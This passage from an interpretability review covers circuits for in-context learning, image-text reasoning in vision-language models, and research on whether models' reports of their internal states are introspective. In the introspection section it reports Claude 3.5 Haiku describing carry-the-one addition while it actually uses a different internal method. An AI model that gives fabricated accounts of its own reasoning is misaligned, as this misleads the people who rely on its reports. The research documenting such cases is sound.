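Swapping familiar labels can test whether a model learns a task from the examples or only recognises one it already knows. If the prompt labels sentences about food "animal" and sentences about animals "food", a model can follow either the examples or the meanings of the words. Earlier work had found that only large models follow the examples. Gao and Gao reproduced this in Qwen3. At 0.6 billion parameters the two answers were about equally likely, and at 8 billion the answer that followed the examples was nearly three times as likely as the other.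 Both influences grew with model size, but the influence of the examples grew faster. A group of attention heads that suppress the influence of word meaning also grew. This is only a correlation across four models, but it is more informative than the behavioural curve alone.

### Rules over arbitrary words

A rule can also concern the arrangement of words rather than their meaning. In "lamp river lamp, stone glass stone, cup tree", the next word should be "cup". Yang and colleagues (2025) found a three-stage circuit for such rules, mainly in Llama 3.1-70B. Some attention heads turn the words into variables, so that both examples become A B A. Others predict the next variable in the pattern, and a final group retrieves the word it stands for.

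In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) traced this circuit as the number of examples grew. Gemma 2-2B completed the A B A pattern correctly 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten, using largely the same heads throughout. She then patched the outputs of 16 heads from a run with ten examples into a run whose prompt contained only the first two words of a pattern, which raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. When the patched outputs came from a run with A B B examples instead, the model tended to give the second word rather than the first.

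A function vector had a similar effect, raising accuracy to 86%, although it was scaled to 25 times its extracted strength. Accuracy was only 13% with the retrieval heads ablated, so the vector apparently needs the later part of the circuit to work. Wessel concludes that the examples feed a circuit already in the weights rather than building a new one. If so, the model recognises the task of repeating the first word, even when it has never seen the particular words together.

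Off-by-one addition is harder to explain as recognition. Given the prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", the answer that fits is 7. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) found that six open models learn this task from examples, and traced how Gemma-2 9B does it. At each answer in the prompt, one group of attention heads seems to detect that the number differs from the expected sum. At the last equals sign, a second group retrieves this information from the earlier answers and writes "+1" into the residual stream. A third group consolidates the result.

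This mechanism is structured like an induction head, but it copies an operation instead of a token. Different heads carry different parts of the operation. One promotes the next number up, another suppresses the number below, and another favours all larger digits. Replacing the outputs of six heads with those from an ordinary addition prompt reduced accuracy on the altered task from 86% to 0%, and the model did normal addition perfectly. The model also uses parts of the mechanism in other tasks, such as addition in base 8.

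A published circuit exists for composing an unfamiliar rule, and it merits grade 3 in Gemma-2 9B. The case is small, since the model can already do addition and add one, and only has to apply these steps in turn. The circuit also complicates the earlier dispute about heads, because in Llama-2 7B the heads that write "+1" include none of the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues found.

### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

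A more ambitious theory holds that a transformer runs a learning algorithm within the forward pass. Its clearest case is linear regression. The prompt gives $n$ pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ that follow some linear rule $y=Wx$, and the network has to predict $y$ for a new input $x_q$. Ordinary training would start from $W=0$ and adjust $W$ to reduce the mean squared error. With learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent gives

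$$W_1=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i^{\top},\qquad \hat y=W_1x_q=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

If a linear model $\hat{y}=wx$ starts at $w=0$ and takes one gradient descent step on half the mean squared error over $N$ example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, its prediction for a new input $x_q$ is $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i(x_i x_q)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. An attention head without a softmax computes the same expression if its keys are the $x_i$, its values the $y_i$ and its query $x_q$. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and $\eta=0.4$, the head outputs the correct answer, $0.2\times(2\cdot 3+4\cdot 6)=6$, without any change to the network's weights.

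Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) gave a construction of this kind and found that small transformers trained on regression problems behave much like it. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) related the computation to ridge regression, a standard statistical method.

Language models differ greatly from this setting. The exact match requires attention without a softmax and a network that can read each $x_i$ together with its $y_i$, while a language model has a softmax, and its training text contains very little regression. Showing that attention *can* carry out gradient descent also doesn't show that training on text leads to it. Several algorithms make nearly the same predictions on linear problems, so matching predictions are weak evidence for any one of them.

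Gao and Gao say that the mechanism they found is a lookup, with "no step that resembles a gradient update". That objection is weaker than it sounds, because the formula above is itself a lookup, which adds up stored labels weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one. The difference shows in the second step:

$$W_2=W_1+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-W_1x_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

Gradient descent compares a model's predictions with the given answers and corrects the errors. A circuit that did this repeatedly would be good evidence for the theory that models learn from examples in the prompt by gradient descent. The attention heads in Gemma-2 9B that seem to respond to a sum that looks wrong are perhaps the nearest thing to an error signal, but nothing in that circuit suggests repeated correction.

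Other details of the labelling circuit fit the theory badly. The sums above don't depend on the order of the examples, but reordering the examples changed Qwen3-4B's odds of the right label by a factor of more than 2.7 on half of the prompts. Gradient descent on one example at a time would depend on order, so the order effect rules out only the simplest version of the theory. A gradient step would also use labels that occur only once, but the repetition gate largely prevents the circuit from using them. For language models, the theory remains an analogy, with no known circuit that implements it.

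### Working out the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent into small game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September on the Standard harness, the software the foundation uses to run all models on equal terms.

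These scores are grade 0 evidence, and the rise could come from better learning within the context, training on similar games, or longer written reasoning. As of December 2026, no published circuit seems to explain how a frontier model composes an unfamiliar rule, either in these games or in the short nonsense-word prompt. The circuits found in small models may not explain it either. Saanum and colleagues doubt that theirs could handle even the older ARC puzzles, static grids with a few worked examples.

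Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The weights were presumably the same in both runs, so much of the difference must come from the text the model received at each step. A circuit for a single forward pass would not account for how that text was chosen.

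## Reasoning across images and text

A frontier model can suggest a meal when given a photograph of a menu and the message "I have 20 dollars and don't eat meat". This is cross-modal reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion that needs both the image and the text. Naming what is in a picture doesn't count, because it needs only the picture.

Most of the mechanistic evidence comes from open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters and from fairly easy questions, such as how many dots a picture contains, where the text only states the task. These experiments show a fair amount about how information gets from an image into a language model, but much less about how the model combines that information with a premise given in words.

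### How an image becomes tokens

A typical vision-language model consists of an image encoder, a projection (also called an adapter) and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. The projection converts these vectors into image tokens in the format the language model uses. The image tokens join the text tokens in a single sequence and go through the same layers. A few models, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, instead keep the image outside the sequence and feed its information into the language model through extra attention blocks.

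Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. It then pools the $64\times 64=4{,}096$ patches into 256 image tokens.

A word's token always starts from the same vector, which the language model has processed throughout its training. An image token's starting vector depends on the picture and need not resemble the vector of any word. How well a model handles image vectors seems to depend on how it was trained. The LLaVA models combine an image encoder with an already trained language model and received relatively little training as a combination, whereas Gemma 3 was trained on images and text together from the start.

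### The same task in words and in pictures

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compares how three open models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) handle five tasks with matching text and image versions. For counting, the model gets either a list such as "car flower banana" or a picture of those objects. The other tasks are simple arithmetic, naming the colour of an object from its position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene.

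Researchers estimated how much each attention head and neuron mattered in the text and image versions of each task. For each version, they kept the smallest set of components, or circuit, that preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right answer. On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components.

Circuits with different components can do the same job. To check this, researchers took the part of one circuit that works at certain token positions and put it in the other.

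| Token positions | Overlap, corrected for chance | Effect of exchanging the parts |
|---|---|---|
| The list or the picture | Close to 0 | As bad as using random components |
| The question | 12% | Small |
| The last token, where the answer appears | 38% | Small |

The two circuits therefore seem to do much the same thing once they have read the data, and they differ mainly in how they process the picture or list itself. The vectors at the image tokens gradually become more similar to those for the matching words, but mostly in later layers, after information from the image tokens has already reached the question's tokens.

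Nikankin and colleagues tried to narrow the gap between accuracy on images and on text by back-patching, which means copying the image tokens' activations from the second half of the network into the first. Biran and colleagues had done the same for two-step questions in text. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap. One result, a gain of 17.8 points for Pixtral-12B on the mood task, raised this average considerably. They also reported results for the best pair of layers in each case, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

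A second pass through some layers might help a model even if late image representations aren't the problem. They therefore back-patched the text versions too, and the gains were smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, though the models were already better at the text versions and had less room to improve.

The work merits grade 2. The circuits account for a stated share of the behaviour, as grade 3 requires, but they are lists of important components, with no tested explanation of the steps those components carry out.

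### Recognising the glacier too late

A model shown a picture of the Perito Moreno Glacier may name it correctly but get its country wrong, even though the language model inside it answers "Argentina" when given the name as text. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, measured how often this happens in 14 models. They first asked each model to identify what was in the picture and discarded the cases it got wrong, so the remaining errors should be failures to recall a fact rather than to recognise the subject. Each model then answered 1,000 questions.

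Eleven of the 14 models recalled fewer facts from pictures than from names. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of them, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
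| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Their explanation is about timing, as it was for two-step questions in text. When the text names the glacier, early MLP blocks can look up facts about it at the tokens of its name, but a LLaVA model doesn't clearly represent a pictured glacier until its middle or late layers.

They tested this on three LLaVA models with large gaps, and on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had little or no gap. When the question was in text, an approximate form of patching found that two places were important, the early layers at the name and the middle-to-late layers at the last token. With pictures, Gemma and Qwen still used both places, but the LLaVA models used only the later one. Results from linear probes were consistent with this. In the LLaVA models, probes could not reliably identify which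 of 50 kinds of object a picture showed until the middle-to-late layers, but in the other two models they could at every layer.

In the most direct test, Venhoff and colleagues used questions that a LLaVA model got wrong and its original language model got right. They ran the language model on the name of the entity in the image, saved the outputs of its early MLP blocks, and inserted them into the LLaVA model's early layers. This corrected 35% of the errors, compared with 16% for inserting the same outputs at random positions and 13% for back-patching.

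The comparison with random positions is a little unfair, because the main method chose the position that pushed the LLaVA model most strongly towards the language model's answer. Nearly two thirds of the errors remained, so late recognition is probably one of several causes. This is solid grade 2 evidence for the LLaVA models.

Back-patching did little for facts in the other study either, with gains of 0.3 to 2.4 points. Perhaps a late representation of a glacier is still not in a form that the early MLP blocks can use.

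The results with written reasoning fit the timing account fairly well. Once a model has written "Perito Moreno", its early layers can look up the name as ordinary text in later forward passes. Both Pixtral models closed the gap with written reasoning. The smallest LLaVA model got slightly worse, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to badly structured answers.

### Attribution graphs for pictures

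In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for Gemma-3-4B on prompts that include an image. They trained a transcoder for each of the model's 34 MLP blocks and grouped the resulting features by hand.

In the main example, the prompt is a picture of Mars followed by "This is the planet". Turning down the middle-layer features for how Mars looks and turning on the corresponding features from a graph for a picture of Earth changed the later features and the output to Earth. Features that respond both to how a thing looks and to what it means appeared only from about layer 20, which fits the late alignment that Nikankin and colleagues measured in other models.

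The graphs also suggest why the model may make the well-known mistake of saying "five" when a picture shows a hand with six fingers. Features for hands in general were strongly active and promoted "five", while those for "6" were no more active than those for unrelated numbers. The model has features for visual counting, but the usual association of hands with five outweighed them here.

When the model processed a picture of the sum "1+2", its middle layers contained features for how a 3 looks, so it may do part of the calculation with visual features. However, Yang and colleagues say it is hard to distinguish features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result.

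All these interventions were run on the replacement model, and the results were judged by inspection. Without a test on the original model, like those run on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Mars result gets grade 2 for the replacement model but is only a good hypothesis about Gemma-3-4B itself.

### Counting dots

Counting is a useful test because the model has to use the picture. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *Counting Circuits* that Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted one to ten black dots correctly only 76% of the time. They then made 100 pairs of pictures with different numbers of dots, such as three and five, and patched activations from the model's run on one picture into its run on the other.

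Before layer 15, patching the image tokens made the model give the other picture's number. From layer 15 on, patching the last token of the prompt had this effect instead, most strongly at layer 23 of 28. The correct number became the top prediction only in the last two layers.

Patching heads one at a time identified 43 of the model's 784 attention heads as important. Some, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attend to the dots and write number words. One of them wrote something close to the Chinese word for "three". Later heads hardly attend to the picture and seem to collect the count from what earlier heads wrote.

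This is grade 2 evidence about the path the count takes through the network. It doesn't explain how the network tells the dots apart or adds them up, because the count already exists by the time a head writes "three". Che and colleagues consider it infeasible to find a complete circuit in models of this size, partly because other heads can take over when one fails.

The paper also argues that counting is a building block of visual reasoning in general. At least ten of the model's twenty most important heads for counting were also among its twenty most important for reasoning-heavy tasks such as visual maths. Fine-tuning the model on 8,000 pictures of dots and polygons, with extra changes aimed at the heads' attention, raised accuracy by 8.4 points on other counting tests and 1.5 points on general visual ones. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same pictures accounted for more than half of both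 gains, so they are weak evidence that the identified heads are responsible.

### When the question changes the picture

In these accounts, the image tokens hold information and the text tokens retrieve it. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) found in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* that text can also change the image tokens' representations. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, putting the question before the picture so that the image tokens could attend to it.

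One experiment compared an object's activations when the question was about that object with those when it wasn't. The average difference is a vector that seems to mark an object as relevant. For example, if the question is how many green shapes are in a picture that has only one, adding the vector to the activations of a blue cross in the picture can change the answer from 1 to 2.

Such edits changed Qwen's answer in 60% of counting cases and nearly always on yes/no and spatial questions. Random vectors of the same size did consistently worse. Vectors from one task usually worked on the others, and vectors made from coloured shapes also worked on photographs.

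This is good grade 2 evidence, and probably the closest any of these experiments comes to cross-modal reasoning, because the text determines how the model processes the image. The effect depends on the order of the prompt, since in a model that processes tokens strictly from left to right, a question placed after the image can't affect the image tokens.

### A search for visual reasoning features

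In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou (2026) tried to isolate features for visual reasoning itself in Qwen3-VL-8B. The test used pictures of coloured shapes on a small grid and seven types of question. Zhou trained a sparse autoencoder at layer 21 and selected two sets of features. The "pattern" set is more active on a particular type of task, and the "global" set is more active on complex reasoning than on plain captioning.

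The interventions rescale the features in a set $S$ at the image tokens:

$$h'=h+\sum_{j\in S}(\lambda-1)\,z_j f_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $f_j$ is its direction. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 removes the features, and setting it to 2 doubles their strength.

Removing the pattern set changed 57% of the model's answers, and removing both sets changed 77%. Doubling the pattern set raised accuracy on the test questions by 0.37 points, or about two questions in 600. Intervening on both sets together lowered accuracy by 1.71 points. Zhou concludes that visual features interfere when combined, because the two sets' average directions partly oppose each other.

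The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion, though it may be right. Zhou used $\lambda=2$ for the pattern set and $\lambda=0.5$ for the combination, to keep the overall size of the two changes equal. According to the formula, $\lambda=0.5$ halves the features, and weakening features that help the model would be expected to lower accuracy even without interference. Shuffled sets of features also changed about as many answers as the combination did, although they reduced accuracy less. Doubling both sets, or amplifying both by a smaller factor if necessary, would be a fairer test.

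It isn't clear that the features concern reasoning, either. Zhou chose layer 21 because a probe there could identify the type of question 99% of the time, but the wording of a question usually reveals its type. The ablations get grade 2 because they show that the model uses these features, but they don't show what it uses them for. Removing features from the image tokens might simply make the shapes harder to recognise.

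### From a photograph to a currency

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asks which currency to bring. The answer is the Argentine peso. No experiment described here covers the whole chain from photograph to currency, but several cover parts of it.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The encoder and projection turn the photograph into image tokens | Known from the design |
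| The network represents the glacier | Grade 1 from probes for everyday objects in five open models; grade 2 for planets in Gemma-3-4B's replacement model |
| Early MLP blocks retrieve "Argentina" | Grade 2 in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which use early layers for pictures as they do for names; often fails in LLaVA models |
| "Argentina" leads to "peso" | A guess for pictures; the evidence for such a step comes from text prompts |
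| The last token's components select the word | Grade 2 in three open models, on simpler tasks |

The chain needs one more step than the question about the legs of the animal that spins webs, because the model must first recognise the glacier. If timing is the main problem, a LLaVA model should be less accurate when asked for the currency than when asked for the country, and this gap should be larger when the model is given a photograph than when it is given the glacier's name. Having the model write the name first should remove much of the difference.

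The model might also link the picture to pesos without using Argentina as a step, if its training data often paired pictures of the glacier with travel advice about pesos. Replacing the model's representation of Argentina with that of Norway in the middle layers would help to distinguish the two routes. If the answer changes to "krone", the model can at least use the country as a step.

### Frontier models, diagrams and video

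The evidence for frontier models is much weaker. Venhoff and colleagues could only measure accuracy for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are both old by now. When a picture replaced the name, accuracy fell by 4 points for GPT-4o and 3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is grade 0 evidence of a milder form of the same problem.

Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature is grade 1 evidence that the model had at least one representation that both images and text could activate. Willison (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, quotes a related finding, which Anthropic presents as preliminary, that a feature for eyes was active on faces drawn with keyboard characters, drawings written as code, and prose about eyes. All of these reach a model as text, so the result is little evidence about pictures that pass through an encoder.

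The J-lens offers a more direct test. The spider experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a written clue about webs. Repeating the swap with a photograph of a spider would show whether the model uses the same middle step when it has to recognise the animal first.

Multi-step reasoning over diagrams is less well explained. To work out what happens when a switch in a wiring diagram opens, a model has to follow lines from part to part and keep track of the path. Nikankin and colleagues left such tasks out because open models performed too poorly on them for an analysis to be informative, but newer open models may be good enough to study.

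The six studies of open models also used only still images. If a model turned each video frame into 256 tokens, as Gemma-3-4B does with a picture, one minute of video at one frame per second would produce 15,360 image tokens. Yang and colleagues needed about 20 hours on a high-end GPU to compute what activates the features in a single graph for one picture. Sound normally enters through its own encoder, so it may not come to resemble text at the same depth as pictures do.

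## Reporting on internal states

The easiest way to investigate how a model recognised a glacier is to ask it. Its answer may well be right, but it is useful as evidence only if it is introspective. An introspective report is true because of the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer is correct, but it learned to say that in training and would say the same whatever its activations were.

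A model's invented report of its own reasoning can be as fluent as an accurate one. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum. Another handles only the last digits, using features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 to promote answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths produce 95. When asked how it got this answer, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and training text must contain many explanations of it. Haiku seems to have learned to explain a different method of addition from the one it uses.

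In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache compare the addition case to choice blindness, in which people give reasons for a choice they did not make.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a genuine report. It has to be accurate, which rules out Haiku's false claim that it adds numbers by carrying. It has to be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. The influence of the state on the report has to stay inside the network. A model that infers from its last three sentences that it is fixated on a topic fails this condition, because any reader could infer the same thing. Finally, the model has to register the state in some way before putting it into words. If an intervention makes a model more likely to say "love", the model may complete "I am thinking about" with "love"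 without having registered anything. Lindsey has only indirect evidence on this last condition.

### Injecting a concept

Concept injection creates an internal state on purpose, so the researcher knows what a true report would be. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words:

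$$v_{\text{bread}}=h_{\text{bread}}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i$$

He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to the residual stream at one layer while it answered.

Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine Claude models tested on 50 words. At the best strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, they noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A response counted only if the model claimed to notice something before it mentioned the word. In 100 trials without an injection, no production model claimed to detect one, though this is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

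Noticing an injected concept is harder to explain than naming it. A "bread" vector makes any model more likely to say "bread", but to answer "yes" when asked whether it detects anything, the model has to respond to the fact that something is out of place. Some failures suggest that a model can name the concept without noticing the injection. With "ocean" injected, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and then remarked on how calm the ocean was.

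The injected vectors might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey tested this by injecting them while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and the model did not say yes more often. This may not hold for every model. Godet (2025) found that steering pushed Mistral-22B towards "Yes" about as much when it was asked whether it believed that 1+1=3 as when it was asked about the injection. The model did later beat chance on a version of the task without a yes-or-no answer.

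The vector might also make the model more likely to bring up bread, and claiming a detection would be the easiest way to do so. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept it liked if it had detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded 18% of the time.

The results depend heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

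He proposes that the model has a mechanism for detecting activations that differ from what the context would normally produce. If normal activations were fixed, one MLP block could do this, with a neuron for each direction in which activations might depart from them. But what counts as normal depends on the prompt, so the mechanism must be more complicated. It must also have developed for another purpose, since models never encounter concept injection in training. He did not test these ideas, so noticing an injected concept gets grade 0 in Opus 4 and 4.1. Injection is an intervention, but here it only creates what the model has to detect and doesn't alter the mechanism that detects it.

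### Prompts and a rival explanation

Later work also found this ability in open models and confirmed that it depends heavily on the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) on Qwen-32B. They injected a concept only while the model read the first turn of a conversation, so any later detection had to rely on stored activations. The model detected 0.3% of injections by default and 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection works. Even by default, the logit lens showed signs of detection in middle layers, but these signs didn't reach the output. A model that fails this test may therefore contain information about the injection that its output doesn't show.

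More encouraging prompts don't always help models detect injections. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B detected fewer injections and gave more false positives when the prompt described injections as strong associations than they did with the original prompt.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested a rival explanation called probability matching. An injection changes the probabilities the model assigns to text. Injecting "bread" presumably makes text about bread more probable, so a prompt about interpretability research becomes improbable. The model could report that something is odd because the prompt is improbable, without access to the injected state as such. Their evidence suggests that probability matching accounts for "some, but not all" of the behaviour, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which doesn't estimate the share. They also found that models could detect an anomaly and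 still make up which concept had been injected.

Even if probability matching explained everything, the report would still be grounded, because the injection causes it. But probability matching would be a poor basis for other self-reports, because it could only detect a mismatch between the text and the model's expectations.

### A circuit for noticing

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives the most detailed account of how a model notices an injected concept. It describes an experiment in which 500 concepts were injected at layer 37 of the 62 layers in Gemma3-27B. The model detected about 39% of the injections and gave no false positives.

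They first tested whether one "yes" direction could explain this. Suppose the model says yes whenever the injected vector $v$ has a large enough positive component along some direction $d$. The component of the opposite vector is

$$(-v)\cdot d=-(v\cdot d)$$

so a vector and its opposite could never both trigger detection. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors, in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions worked. Among pairs of concepts that it usually missed, the figure was 3.2%.

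A single direction still explains part of the effect. The researchers computed this direction as the average difference between well-detected and poorly detected concepts. When they replaced a well-detected concept's component along it with that of the poorly detected group, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing everything except that component also reduced detection, to 44.4%.

To find which parts of the model are involved in detecting an injection, researchers replaced the output of each later MLP block with its average from runs without injection. Replacing the layer 45 output had the largest effect, lowering the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. No single attention head made a noticeable difference.

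They then used transcoders to find features that favour "No" in the answer. The score for a feature $f$ is

$$s_f=z_f\; w_f\cdot(u_{\text{Yes}}-u_{\text{No}})$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's activation, $w_f$ is the direction it writes, and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the unembedding vectors for the two words. The 200 features with the most negative scores are the candidate "gates". They tend to be most active when nothing has been injected, and a strong injection in either direction suppresses them. Many are also active in ordinary text just before or during negative answers, which suggests that they produce a default "No".

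When the researchers reset the gates in injected runs to their values from runs without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gate values into runs without an injection, the model reported detecting a thought up to 25.1% of the time, about 64% of the normal rate. Intervening on the 200 features that most favour "Yes" had almost no effect. Gemma3-27B apparently reports a thought mainly because the features that favour "No" are suppressed.

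Something has to suppress the gates, and a simple feature can't respond to injections in both directions by itself. An invented example with one axis shows how earlier features can solve this. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of the injection, which may be negative, and let $c_+$ and $c_-$ be two features that each respond to one direction:

$$c_+=\max(0,\alpha),\qquad c_-=\max(0,-\alpha),\qquad g=\max(0,\;10-2c_+-2c_-)$$

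The gate $g$ has the value 10 when $\alpha$ is 0, and 2 when $\alpha$ is either 4 or −4.

In Gemma3-27B, hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" play the role of $c_+$ and $c_-$. They are most common in the layers just after the injection. Some relate to the injected concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and abrupt transitions in informal text, which would fit the kind of general surprise signal that probability matching requires.

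When the researchers removed the carriers' response to an injection, the activity of the most important gate roughly doubled. This is weaker support than it seems, because they had selected carriers partly for their suppressive connections to the gates. As a control, they also removed features with weak connections, which changed little. However, removing the top-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly. The researchers think each carrier contributes a little evidence and no small group is essential.

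Noticing an injection therefore merits grade 3 in Gemma3-27B, mostly because of the gates. The account explains less well which concepts the model notices. The model detected "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" never, but the main gate's activity correlates with detection at only −0.228, which explains about 5% of the variation. The role of attention is also unclear.

Naming the concept relies largely on other parts of the model. To measure naming separately, the researchers started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought and let it fill in the concept. Naming worked best when they injected the concept in late layers, and noticing worked best when they injected it in the middle ones. Resetting the gates reduced naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so the model often retains information about a thought it would deny having. This may be what happened with the calm ocean in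 Opus 4.1.

### What training adds

Before post-training, Gemma3-27B can't distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. The base model reports an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one. The base versions of Claude that Lindsey tested didn't distinguish them either.

OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, has public checkpoints from each stage of training, so researchers can see when the ability to detect injections appears. Supervised finetuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, did not produce it. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. After DPO, false positives fell to nearly zero and the model detected some injections.

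The researchers then gave the supervised checkpoint small amounts of further training. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points.

| Further training | Difference |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Supervised finetuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

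The contrast between good and bad answers seems to matter more than the subject of the training data. The ability remained when any one subject area was removed, and training on any one alone produced it to some extent. Nobody has explained how this kind of training builds gates. The main gate's response to injection is much weaker in the base version of Gemma3-27B, so post-training probably develops the mechanism rather than just revealing it.

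Post-training also seems to suppress the ability. Many models learn to deny having thoughts, and the researchers suspected that this made Gemma3-27B deny real detections. They ablated the direction in its activations responsible for refusals. At a lower injection strength than before, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model also named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. The model became much more likely to report an injection but no more accurate about its content, since it named the right concept in 43% of its detections before the ablation and 38% after.

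The main gate still responded to injections in the modified model, so it isn't just a refusal mechanism. In another experiment, the researchers trained a fixed vector to improve introspection and added it on every prompt. Detection of concepts absent from its training rose by 74.7 percentage points, with no false positives. A fixed vector can't encode which concept will be injected, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. But the training also taught the exact form of the answer, so the gain may reflect more confident reporting.

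### A workspace for reportable concepts

The gate circuit doesn't explain what makes a concept available to be named. The leading proposal is based on global workspace theory in neuroscience. In that theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space serves as this workspace in Claude models. They take no position on subjective experience. They looked for five properties, mainly in Sonnet 4.5.

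| Property | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The model thinks of a sport, and the researchers swap "Soccer" for "Rugby" in lens coordinates | It names rugby |
| Control on request | The model concentrates on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting | "Orange" tops the lens readout |
| Reasoning | The spider and ant swap described earlier | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
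| Flexible use | The France and China swap described earlier | One swap changes the answers to several questions |
| Selectivity | They swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works on a Spanish passage | It says the passage is French but continues it in Spanish |

The first property is partly true by construction, because the J-lens picks out directions that make the model say particular words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without the lens, using Lindsey's method, and split each into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component carried only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. But when they scaled both parts to the same size and swapped them in the sport task and similar tasks, the J-space component brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Blocking the remainder from re-entering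 the J-space reduced the remainder's effect to zero.

This split doesn't entirely avoid the circularity. The J-space component consists of the directions most likely to raise the score of related words, so it should do better in a test of which word the model says. The two-step questions are stronger evidence because their answers differ from the word the researchers swapped.

Selectivity is also less circular, and line lengths are a good example. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with a fixed line width, it breaks the lines in about the right place. The lens shows no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties makes no difference. When the model is asked how long a line is, it answers 46. In this case the lens does show numbers, and the same swap changes the answer to 65. The network has the count in both cases, but the count seems to enter the J-space only when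 the model is asked for it.

A broader test removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position over a band of layers, sparing words that the model was about to say. Even with the heaviest version of this ablation, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on:

- multiple-choice knowledge questions
- judging sentiment and grammatical acceptability
- finding the odd one out
- extracting an answer from a passage

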